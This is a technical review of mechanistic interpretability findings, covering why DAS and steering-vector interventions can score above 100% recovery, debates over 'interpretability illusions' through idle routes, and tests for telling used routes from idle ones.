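The exceptions also support the explanation. Of the 28 cases in which cross-entropy could have exceeded 100% but didn't, 27 involve sentences where the base answer is "ever", a word that needs a suitable context such as "no" or "if". The models gave "ever" a median probability of only 0.3% to 0.6%. Lowering it further would raise the logit difference considerably but barely change the cross-entropy, so training would do little to lower it. In the remaining case, one of the three training runs performed far worse than the others.

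### Other explanations for the excess

A learned direction could exceed 100% for a good reason if the two sentences differ in more than the feature being tested. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the subject can change from "senators" to "minister", so the noun changes along with the number. If the new noun pushed the output back towards the base answer, copying the whole state would include that push, while copying only a direction for number would leave it out.

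Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the subject's grammatical number changed. Cross-entropy DAS still scored above 100% in all 84 cases. The median per model ranged from 120% to 214%, compared with 117% to 209% on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. However, these pairs can't separate the subject's number from some other feature of the plural form.

Overfitting doesn't explain the excess either, since DAS also scores above 100% on sentences it wasn't trained on. It did so on new IOI templates in all 13 cases with two names, and on RAVEL's separate test prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed 100%. Testing on new sentences can reveal a direction that works only for particular names or cities, but not one that pushes every answer too far.

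The excess over 100% often disappeared when the test sentences had a different structure from the training sentences. Directions trained on movie reviews and tested on other templates had a median recovery of 83%, and directions tested on new constructions from Kumon and Yanaka had a median of 45%. But on many of these tests no single direction could exceed 100%, so the drop doesn't show that the directions had become more faithful to the model.

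Larger models had a larger excess. The recovery of cross-entropy DAS grew from the smallest to the largest of three sizes by a factor of 1.16 in Pythia, 1.18 in Qwen2.5 and 1.29 in Llama. It grew by another factor of 1.09 between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. These are all base models, so the results may differ for models trained to follow instructions.

### Inside the network

Most sites at earlier layers are partial cuts, so the researchers had to measure the effect of patching the whole state at each one. They did this at every second layer of six models with up to a billion parameters, for each region of the sentence, such as the subject or the verb. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 14 percentage points.

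When patching a learned direction recovers more than patching the whole state, the score is rarely above 100%. In the movie reviews, patching the whole state of the verb at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B recovers 9%, while patching the DAS direction recovers 86%. Someone who saw only the 86% would probably conclude that the model keeps most of the review's sentiment in that state. Checking only for scores above 100% would miss this case, so Tanyel and Ayvaz base their three-step reporting check on the comparison with the whole state.

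Whole-state patching at one site could understate the site's role if the model needs information from two places at once. To allow for this, the researchers also measured how much patching a site adds when another region of the same layer is patched too, and used the larger of the two effects. DAS still had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect after this allowance. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

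Another possibility is that DAS isolates a real feature whose effect is cancelled by another feature at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that only the net effect reaches the output. At nine in ten of the 4,300 sites, the upper limit of the confidence interval for that net effect was below 1.3% of the total effect. This is good evidence that the model passes on very little from these sites for these sentences. But the direction could still represent the concept, because two features that cancel in these sentences might not cancel in others.

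The choice of loss mattered here too. Training with a squared error toward the total effect still produced a larger effect than copying the whole state, by a median of 9 points compared with 11 for cross-entropy, because a single site normally produces only part of the total. When the target was instead the effect of copying the whole state at that site, the learned effect ended up close to it. That can be expected from a loss that rewards matching a number, so researchers can learn little about the model from this result alone, but it does show that the size of a learned effect depends on the target they set.

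A direction can have more effect than the whole state without being trained. Summed over all sites, excluding IOI, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect.

### The share that runs through attention

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in what the attention heads read. A head gives each position a score, and the scores determine the weights that set how much the head reads from each position. The score depends on the state at that position, so the geometry of the two-dimensional example applies here too. If switching the input leaves a position's score unchanged, copying the whole state doesn't raise that position's weight. Copying only the part along a direction halfway between the change in the state and the gradient of the score can still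 raise it, and the head then reads from a position it would otherwise barely use.

A very low weight stays low after a small rise in its score, but a larger rise can increase it a lot. For example, if a position has a weight of 1%, its score must rise by about 4.6 for the weight to reach 50%. Copying a learned direction can raise the score by this much when copying the whole state doesn't.

To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch while holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run.

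| Quantity, added up over sites | Share removed by holding attention fixed |
|---|---|
| Effect of whole-state patching | 10% |
| Effect of cross-entropy DAS | 39% |
| Excess of DAS over whole-state patching | 58% |
| Effect of DAS at the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching shows none | 75% |

At the verb in layer 10, holding attention fixed reduced DAS's recovery from 86% to 9%, about the same as whole-state patching. The 86% is also an average of two very different results. One of the three trained directions worked almost only on pairs that switched the review from positive to negative. On pairs that switched it from negative to positive, it moved the answer by only 3% of the total effect.

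The share of DAS's effect that depends on attention varies between tasks. Holding attention fixed removed a median of 57% to 72% of the effect, depending on the model, on tasks about words such as "ever" and about questions with a missing object, but only 16% to 26% on subject–verb agreement. When the copying is done at the readout, holding attention fixed removes nothing because no attention heads come later, so the excess there comes entirely from the geometry of the state.

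### Where the first-order theory stops working

The theory treats the rest of the model as linear, which is a good approximation at the readout. The median error in the predicted effect of copying the whole state ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% across models. Gemma-2-9B was the main exception because it passes its logits through a nonlinear function that limits their size. Its best directions exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after the researchers removed the limit.

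The theory is much weaker inside the network. Its predicted excess ranked the sites within a task only moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, whose response to changes is strongly curved. The finding that DAS exceeds whole-state patching at about 90% of sites doesn't depend on the theory, since the researchers measured both effects directly.

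The addition rule also requires the parts to be at right angles to each other. Sparse autoencoder features generally aren't, so their effects don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole state. Researchers can still compare patching one feature with patching the whole state at the same site, but a larger effect from the feature doesn't imply that the rest of the state has an opposing effect.

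### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym scores each method by taking its best region in every layer and averaging the scores over the layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided each published score by the corresponding score for whole-state patching. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes, and DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. DAS is the only method trained on the effect of the patch, and the others rarely scored higher than whole-state patching.

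Arora and colleagues had already suspected that much of DAS's advantage came from training on the model's outputs. As a control, they trained DAS to make the model produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she", and subtracted the resulting score from its score on the real task. On Pythia-6.9b, this reduced DAS's score to 2.48, below whole-state patching at 4.36. DAS could even find directions with an effect in a newly initialised model that had not been trained. This kind of control corrects the score for a whole task, but it can't identify which sites have an inflated effect.

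Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's code mistakenly swapped the token positions of the two sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. When they reran the experiments on the five smallest models with corrected code, the difference-of-means method's score rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. The mistake therefore explains why some other methods scored poorly. It doesn't explain DAS's high scores, because DAS still beat whole-state patching on all 19 tasks after the correction.

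The lead of DAS over whole-state patching is almost entirely excess, rather than a result of finding better regions of the sentence. When the researchers rebuilt the maps for six models, whole-state patching had about the same effect at the regions where DAS did best as at its own best regions.

The comparison affects the meaning of the ranking more than Arora and colleagues' conclusions about the model. They inferred from their map of Pythia-1b that information about a negative word such as "No" moves first to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effects along the same route. But DAS also recovers 110% to 140% at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where the information has largely moved to later words and whole-state patching recovers at most 6%. Holding attention fixed removes at least 97% of this DAS effect.

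### The 109.8% sentiment direction

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reported the DAS direction that scored 109.8%. They trained it on short movie reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ..., I ... it", to maximise the logit difference between positive and negative endings in Pythia-1.4b, and reported results for the best layer. Directions from other methods scored between 62.7% and 73.9% on the same reviews, and a random direction scored 0.4%. On sentences from real reviews, the DAS direction's score fell to 47.0%.

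Tigges and colleagues describe patching the adjective and the verb, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the published 109.8% comes from code that patches every position in the layer, which is a complete cut. The code trains the direction on the adjective alone, so training didn't optimize for a larger effect from patching every position. The explanation that fits the readout results therefore doesn't apply directly.

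The excess over 100% may not be real. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the same code on seven models, with three training runs each and only 22 to 28 test prompts per model. Their confidence intervals account for the method's selection of the best layer.

| Model | Recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83.2% | 62.1% to 102.6% |
| Pythia-160m | 109.9% | 80.6% to 132.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 198.8% | 91.9% to 271.0% |
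| Pythia-1b | 84.1% | 56.3% to 108.5% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 114.7% | 85.0% to 137.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124.9% | 81.8% to 160.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.0% | 69.5% to 87.3% |

The interval for Pythia-1.4b includes both the published 109.8% and 100%, so the original result is compatible with no excess over 100%. Only Pythia-410m comes close to clearly exceeding 100%. Its interval starts at 104.8% without a correction for the small number of prompts, and the researchers chose how to calculate the interval after seeing the first of the model's three runs. The best-known example of copying part of a state doing more than copying all of it is therefore much weaker evidence than the 1,096 cases at the readout.

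### What accuracy can and cannot show

Many benchmarks, including RAVEL and most of MIB, score accuracy instead of the size of the effect. Their measure, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the patched model gives the correct answer for the source input. Patching the whole state at the readout reproduces the source run exactly, so its accuracy is the same as the unpatched model's. If patching a learned direction scores higher, it has made the model answer correctly for some source inputs that the unpatched model gets wrong.

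About half of the excesses in logit difference also appear in accuracy. Cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole readout in 1,103 cases, including a few where the search for the largest effect found no clear excess. Its accuracy was significantly higher in 555 of these cases and significantly lower in 13. In another 317, both methods were correct on every test pair, so neither could score higher. Inside the network, DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 sites, and its accuracy was significantly higher at 8,800 of them.

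Ranking by accuracy can also penalize directions that stay close to the model's behaviour. Each model's median accuracy at the readout was 96% to 100% for cross-entropy DAS, 93% to 97% for whole-state patching and 86% to 94% for squared-error directions. The squared-error directions come close to the right average effect but miss it slightly on individual pairs, which is probably enough to change the answer when the model has only a weak preference. Ranking the three by accuracy would put cross-entropy DAS first, even though it overshoots most.

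## Does the extra effect use a route that the model normally leaves idle?

A patch can change the output only through connections that the model already has, but the model may not use all of them on ordinary inputs. A trained direction could therefore succeed by sending information along a route that normally carries none. The effect would be real, but it would be weak evidence of how the model usually works. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how common this is and whether to call it an error.

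Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call it an interpretability illusion. They point out that a direction needs two properties before patching it can change the output. Its value must differ between the two inputs, or the patch copies nothing new, and later computation must respond to it. A direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts:

- A disconnected part differs between the inputs, but nothing later in the model responds to it.
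- A dormant part can affect the output, but it hardly differs between the inputs.

Patching the disconnected part or the dormant part alone does almost nothing, but patching a direction that combines them uses the difference in the disconnected part to change the dormant part.

### A network with three hidden numbers

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input, x, to its output. It first computes three hidden numbers, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and then combines them:

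Output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

Here h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant and h3 carries the signal. The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

| What the patch copies | Hidden numbers after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Both h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

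The halfway direction depends on the sum of h1 and h2, which is 1 for the base and 5 for the source. To raise the sum by 4, the patch adds 2 to each. The change in h1 has no effect, but h2 is now 2, a value that no input produces. Since h2 has a weight of 2, this adds 4 to the output.

The recovery score is exactly 100%, the same as for h3, so the score alone doesn't show that the patch uses an idle route. If the weight on h2 were 3, the network would still copy every ordinary input correctly, but patching the halfway direction would give 7, a recovery of 150%. The overshoot has no upper limit, because the weight on an idle route can be any size without changing the network's ordinary behaviour.

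### The layer-8 MLP in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the final position about whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

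This MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix turns the neurons' activity back into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of neuron activity are therefore disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on the rest of the model.

The researchers used DAS to train one direction in these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final position. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store", each followed by John giving something away. The right answer is "Mary" in both, so the total effect is close to zero and can't serve as the denominator. They used a different score:

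Reduction = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

A reduction of 100% means the model assigns both names equal probability, and 200% would mean it favours "John" as strongly as it used to favour "Mary", so these percentages aren't recovery scores in the usual sense. A patch that transfers only the name order should exceed 100%, because it makes the name movers avoid the wrong position and copy the repeated name.

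| What the patch copies | Reduction | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Trained MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the final position | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Trained residual direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, but patching one direction in it removes almost half of the logit difference. Most of this reduction depends on activity that the output matrix discards. The MLP's output hardly distinguishes the two name orders along the direction that the name movers respond to, but after the one-direction patch it distinguishes them strongly and in reverse.

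The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain this. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is strong evidence that the effect comes from the MLP's position in the network rather than anything it learned about names.

They expect the same to happen in most MLPs between two communicating components. The neurons receive the information passing through the residual stream, and the output matrix can write in almost any direction, so both kinds of part should usually be available.

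### Why they accept the residual-stream direction

The residual direction also has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%, but Makelov and colleagues accept it as faithful. DAS trained it to change the logit difference as much as possible, so the geometry of the state could account for the excess without any idle route. Their evidence concerns how the direction produces its effect:

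- Removing the part that the name movers can't respond to leaves most of the effect.
- The direction is close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.
- The residual stream differs strongly along this direction between the two name orders, even without a patch.
- The earlier heads that detect the name order write to it.

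The location of the patch also helps, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the final position passes through the residual stream and so can't bypass the patch. In the MLP, by contrast, the real signal goes around the patched neurons.

The first test is less clear-cut here than in the MLP because every direction in the residual stream affects some later head. The researchers had to count only the three main name movers, which respond to 192 of the 768 dimensions. All this evidence also concerns only the route. A patch can use the normal route and still activate it more strongly than any ordinary input would, so a faithful direction doesn't by itself make the extra 17 points part of the model's normal behaviour.

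### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and describe these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Inputs naturally make a layer's activity vary in directions that later layers ignore. A direction that captures real information will usually overlap with some of these ignored directions, so it can lose part of its effect when the overlap is removed and still capture real information.

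They demonstrate this with h3, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the second part raises it to 1.8. That is just 20% of the effect, so by this test the direction counts as an illusion even though it is faithful.

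The result depends on whether the second part is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its original length of about 0.45, whereas the test that Makelov and colleagues describe would rescale it to 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h3 passes, but so does the halfway direction. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. Neither version identifies the idle route in this network.

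The test does work if h1 and h2 form an MLP and h3 is the residual stream that bypasses it, as in GPT-2. Then only the h2 part of the halfway direction matters, and patching h2 does nothing. So the test's result depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between components. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and show that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the halfway direction look like the real one. They defend the usual boundaries on the grounds that attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions.

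Wu and colleagues also question the experiments because the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% reduction can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This warning about the measure is fair, but the logit difference here averages about 3.5, and removing 46.7% of it leaves about 1.9. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share such a signal, and that three components with this much effect would flip the answer.

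In their second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL to change facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The directions worked in many layers where patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. The objection to this experiment is stronger because, unlike the IOI directions, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only have learned to produce one particular answer.

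Another possible defence is that the MLP contains two useful signals that normally cancel each other, much as the negative name movers cancel part of what the name movers write. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because it would require near-perfect cancellation in almost every MLP along the way, and because the effect also appears with random weights.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching the trained direction flipped about 70% of answers when applied in the residual stream and 4% when applied in the MLP. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Geiger, who led the original work on DAS, co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The conference version reports that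 the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The two sides still disagree about whether an effect through an idle route is a mistake or a discovery, and about how often it occurs.

Whether it matters that an intervention uses a normally idle route depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control a model may not care which route the intervention takes. But if the model normally leaves the route through its layer-8 MLP idle, it would be wrong to claim that the model stores name order there.

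### Maps that can do the task themselves

DAS limits the problem somewhat by searching only for linear subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may use any function to map the network's states to the algorithm's steps. A sufficiently flexible function can carry out the algorithm itself, so even a perfect match is no evidence of how the network works.

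Requiring a linear function avoids this extreme, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for better accuracy. Linear methods can also give misleading results, since DAS found directions with an effect in random MLP weights and in an untrained model.

### States that the model does not normally reach

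In the toy network, the idle route opens because the patch gives h2 a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* studies how interventions put models into states that they don't normally reach. Such states are hard to avoid. For example, if a model's normal states fill a circle, combining the horizontal position of one state with the vertical position of another can produce a state outside the circle. The paper found that interventions using mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and DAS produce such states in practice.

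A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, or if it doesn't matter for the claim being tested. It is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden route or changes behaviour in some other context. The paper's example of a hidden route has three units whose outputs are never negative. The class is A if the outputs add up to more than zero and B otherwise.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
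|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary example of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second ordinary example of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First example of B, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second example of B, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch adds the average difference between A and B to each example of B. Both B examples now count as A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary example. The patched totals average 0.375, the same as the average of the ordinary totals for A, so the recovery score is 100%.

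The proposed remedy is an extra training penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should produce a state that means "plural subject, present tense". The researchers average ordinary states with that meaning and penalise the patched state for its distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to ordinary ones without reducing DAS's accuracy.

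In a small artificial classifier, training with only a version of this loss cut the distance between patched and ordinary states to 0.007, from 0.032 with normal DAS training. Accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for about 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes.

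The remedy penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and the better results on new classes come only from artificial tasks. The researchers say that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden routes but don't eliminate it, and they have no general method for telling which departures are harmful.

### Routes planted on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which routes an ordinary language model uses, so it is hard to check whether a test for idle routes works. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding idle routes to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The added routes stay inactive on every test prompt but can activate when an intervention produces an unusual state. Switching them off shows whether a successful patch depended on them.

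DAS often relied on an idle route when one was easy to use, but not always. When a planted route involved individual neurons doing something unusual, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" got more than half of their margin from that route. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The strength of the intervention also mattered. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models, then applied its directions to models with planted routes at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength. The planted routes dominated 31% to 63% of the successes on the "he" or "she" task in the three larger models, even though DAS had not been trained on them. An intervention that is too strong can therefore use an idle route by accident.

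The planted routes show what DAS can do, but not how often ordinary models contain such routes. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on unusual neuron activity. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the state's main directions of variation. When they barred one or four of those main directions, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious. That was only about 50 of 155 successes, and nobody can switch off a natural route to confirm them.

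These low rates cover only MLP neurons at the final position. Attention can also open a normally idle route, and it accounted for more than half of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found inside the network.

### Telling a used route from an idle one

Measuring how far the patched state is from ordinary states, the most obvious test, works badly. Liu and Chen scored tests on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the "he" or "she" task, two common distance measures scored below chance, at 0.21 to 0.46, because successes through planted routes were often closer to ordinary states than genuine successes were. A small change may be enough to activate an idle route, while the normal route can need a larger one.

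Tests that look at what happens after the patch work better. Liu and Chen's test limits each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better in most cases, but was no better than chance on one task in Qwen2.5-7B.

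Penalising unusual later activity during training can also steer DAS away from idle routes. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2 small, the penalty cut the share of successes that mainly used planted routes from almost all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped less when DAS was barred from the genuine signal. It reduced the number of false successes, but nearly all the remaining successes still used planted routes.

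| Test | Sign of an idle route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole component | The direction has an effect but the component doesn't | Useful signals may cancel |
| Remove the disconnected part | Most of the effect disappears | Depends on the component's boundaries |
| Trace the direction in ordinary runs | Earlier components don't write to it, or the expected later ones don't respond | Requires knowledge of the circuit |
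| Limit later neurons to their normal ranges | The answer loses much of its margin | Misses unusual combinations and attention |
| Hold attention at its unpatched values | The effect disappears | Normal routes can also change attention |

Tracing the direction in ordinary runs gives the most direct evidence, because it shows whether the model uses the route when nobody intervenes. The other tests can cast doubt on a direction, but passing them doesn't prove it is faithful. The recovery score can't replace any of these tests, since the idle routes in both toy examples scored exactly 100%.

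## What does it mean when a steering vector beats the prompt or training it imitates?

In most of the experiments so far, the reference was the model's own behaviour on an ordinary input. In steering studies, it is often the model's behaviour with a few-shot prompt, which contains worked examples of a task, or after further training. The floor is the same model without the examples or the extra training. The recovery score then compares two ways of improving a model, and either could work better. A score above 100% is therefore less surprising here than when part of a state outperforms the whole state, but it can still have several causes that lead to different conclusions about the model.

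### Vectors that stand in for examples

A language model that reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" will usually continue with "Cairo", although nobody has told it what the task is. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues separately proposed that a model condenses such examples into a vector, which researchers can extract and use in place of the examples. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe the two methods:

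- To get a task vector, Hendel and colleagues run a prompt with examples and save the internal state at its last token in one layer. They then run a question without examples and overwrite the matching state with the saved one.
- To get a function vector, Todd and colleagues average each attention head's output over many prompts with examples. They rank the heads by how well these averages restore the right answer when the examples in the prompt are random pairs. The sum of the top heads' averages is the function vector, which they add to the residual stream.

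Neither method transfers everything the examples contribute. A task vector replaces the state at one position, so later layers still use the states at the other positions, which were computed without any examples. As with the partial cuts discussed earlier, we have no particular reason to expect such a vector to score exactly 100%.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, train the vector instead. They add it to the model's state while the model reads a question without examples, and adjust it to minimise:

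Loss = −log p(correct answer | question, vector)

The few-shot prompt doesn't appear in this formula, so the vector doesn't have to match the accuracy that examples produce. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on seven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and the sentiment of film reviews. With eight examples in the prompt, the model's average accuracy was slightly under 80%. The table gives its average with each kind of vector.

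| Where the vector goes | Task vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight examples in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

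The learned vector in the first row scores about 4 points higher than the examples, which is a recovery of roughly 104% to 108% for any floor between 0% and 30%. The extracted vectors reach less than half the accuracy of the examples, and they make the model worse when the prompt already contains the examples.

The learned vector's advantage more likely comes from training on correct answers than from removing noise. Averaging over many prompts should cancel the quirks in any particular set of examples that can mislead the model. But function vectors average over many prompts and still fall far short of a single prompt with eight examples, which counts against noise removal as an explanation for overshoots.

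Part of what training adds may be the right answer words. Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, to the other six tasks. With this vector, the model scored 46.2% on RTE, a similar test that also uses the answers "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the other five. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the vector seems to have carried over the answer words but little ability to choose between them.

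### Vectors that stand in for training

Some steering vectors come close to reproducing the benefit of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied image and video generators, which start from random noise and repeatedly predict how to change it until a picture emerges. They froze each base model and added vectors that were the same for every prompt and every part of the picture. They fitted these vectors to make the base model's predictions match those of the RL-trained model, without using the reward. For comparison, they also steered with the average difference between the two models' internal states.

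| Base model | What the training rewarded | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | Human preference, fewer constraints in training | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct arrangement of objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference, another scorer | 79.0% | 96.3% |
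| Wan2.1 (video) | Video quality | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain for the six image models and more than 100% for one video model. The excess is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 106.5% to 118.0%. Meral and colleagues explain that the vectors imitate the trained model's predictions imperfectly, and the errors can raise the reward as well as lower it. On a different measure of video quality, the same vectors recovered most but not all of the gain.

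Vectors trained on the reward itself reached 104.6% recovery for legible text and 103.6% for human preference, compared with 94.4% and 90.8% for the fitted vectors. The kind of vector and the base model were the same, so the objective probably made the difference, much as it did for DAS.

Training on the score doesn't guarantee an overshoot, however. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trains vectors at every layer on the same kind of reward as full fine-tuning. On six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% with the vectors and 43.8% with full fine-tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 25.8% and 26.4%. Full fine-tuning is harder to beat than a few-shot prompt that nobody has optimised, because it is also trained on the score and can change far more of the model.

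In the same experiments, the recovery figure depends heavily on which untrained score is used as the floor. Without training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 14.3% when it samples each token at random according to its probabilities, but 24.8% when it always takes the most probable token. A single trained vector at the last layer reaches 29.4% with random sampling, which is a recovery of 51% from the first floor and 24% from the second. Starting the answer with the word "To" gives the base model about three quarters of that vector's gain.

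In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, steering recovered only 40.0% of the gain from training on pairs of better and worse answers. The steering vector is the starting model's average state when it follows the text it has been given minus its average state when it relies on memory. Raising the steering strength from 30 to 40 lowered the recovery to about 33%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Prompting the model to rely on the text, without steering, recovered about 30%.

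In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids, including the one that recovered 107.4%, the thinking model that serves as the reference also helps choose the vectors. The hybrids' scores therefore don't show what a base model could do with a fixed vector alone.

### From 0.19 to 0.60 on competition maths

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger overshoot. They studied Qwen3-8B, a hybrid reasoning model. In thinking mode, it writes long reasoning before its answer. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty reasoning section, so the model goes straight to the answer. The researchers used RL to improve its accuracy in non-thinking mode, rewarding only correct final answers.

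They also steered the original model without training it. Their vector is the average state at layer 18 during thinking-mode responses minus the average during non-thinking responses. They added it at every token the model generated, and a strength of 1 adds the full difference between the modes. In the table, the floor is the unsteered model's accuracy of 0.189, and the reference is the RL-trained model's 0.43.

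| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Recovery | Average length in tokens | Reflection words per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, no steering | 0.189 | 0% | 2,800 | 1.9 |
| Strength 0.25 | 0.200 | 5% | 3,600 | 4.0 |
| Strength 0.5 | 0.289 | 41% | 6,200 | 12.4 |
| Strength 0.75 | 0.467 | 115% | 9,200 | 32.6 |
| Strength 1 | 0.600 | 171% | 15,800 | 81.2 |
| RL-trained, non-thinking | 0.43 | 100% | 7,200 | 13.0 |
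| Original model, thinking | 0.74 | 229% | 16,000–18,000 | about 120–130 |

At full strength, the steered model writes more than twice as much as the RL-trained model and uses about six times as many reflection words, such as "wait" and "let me check".

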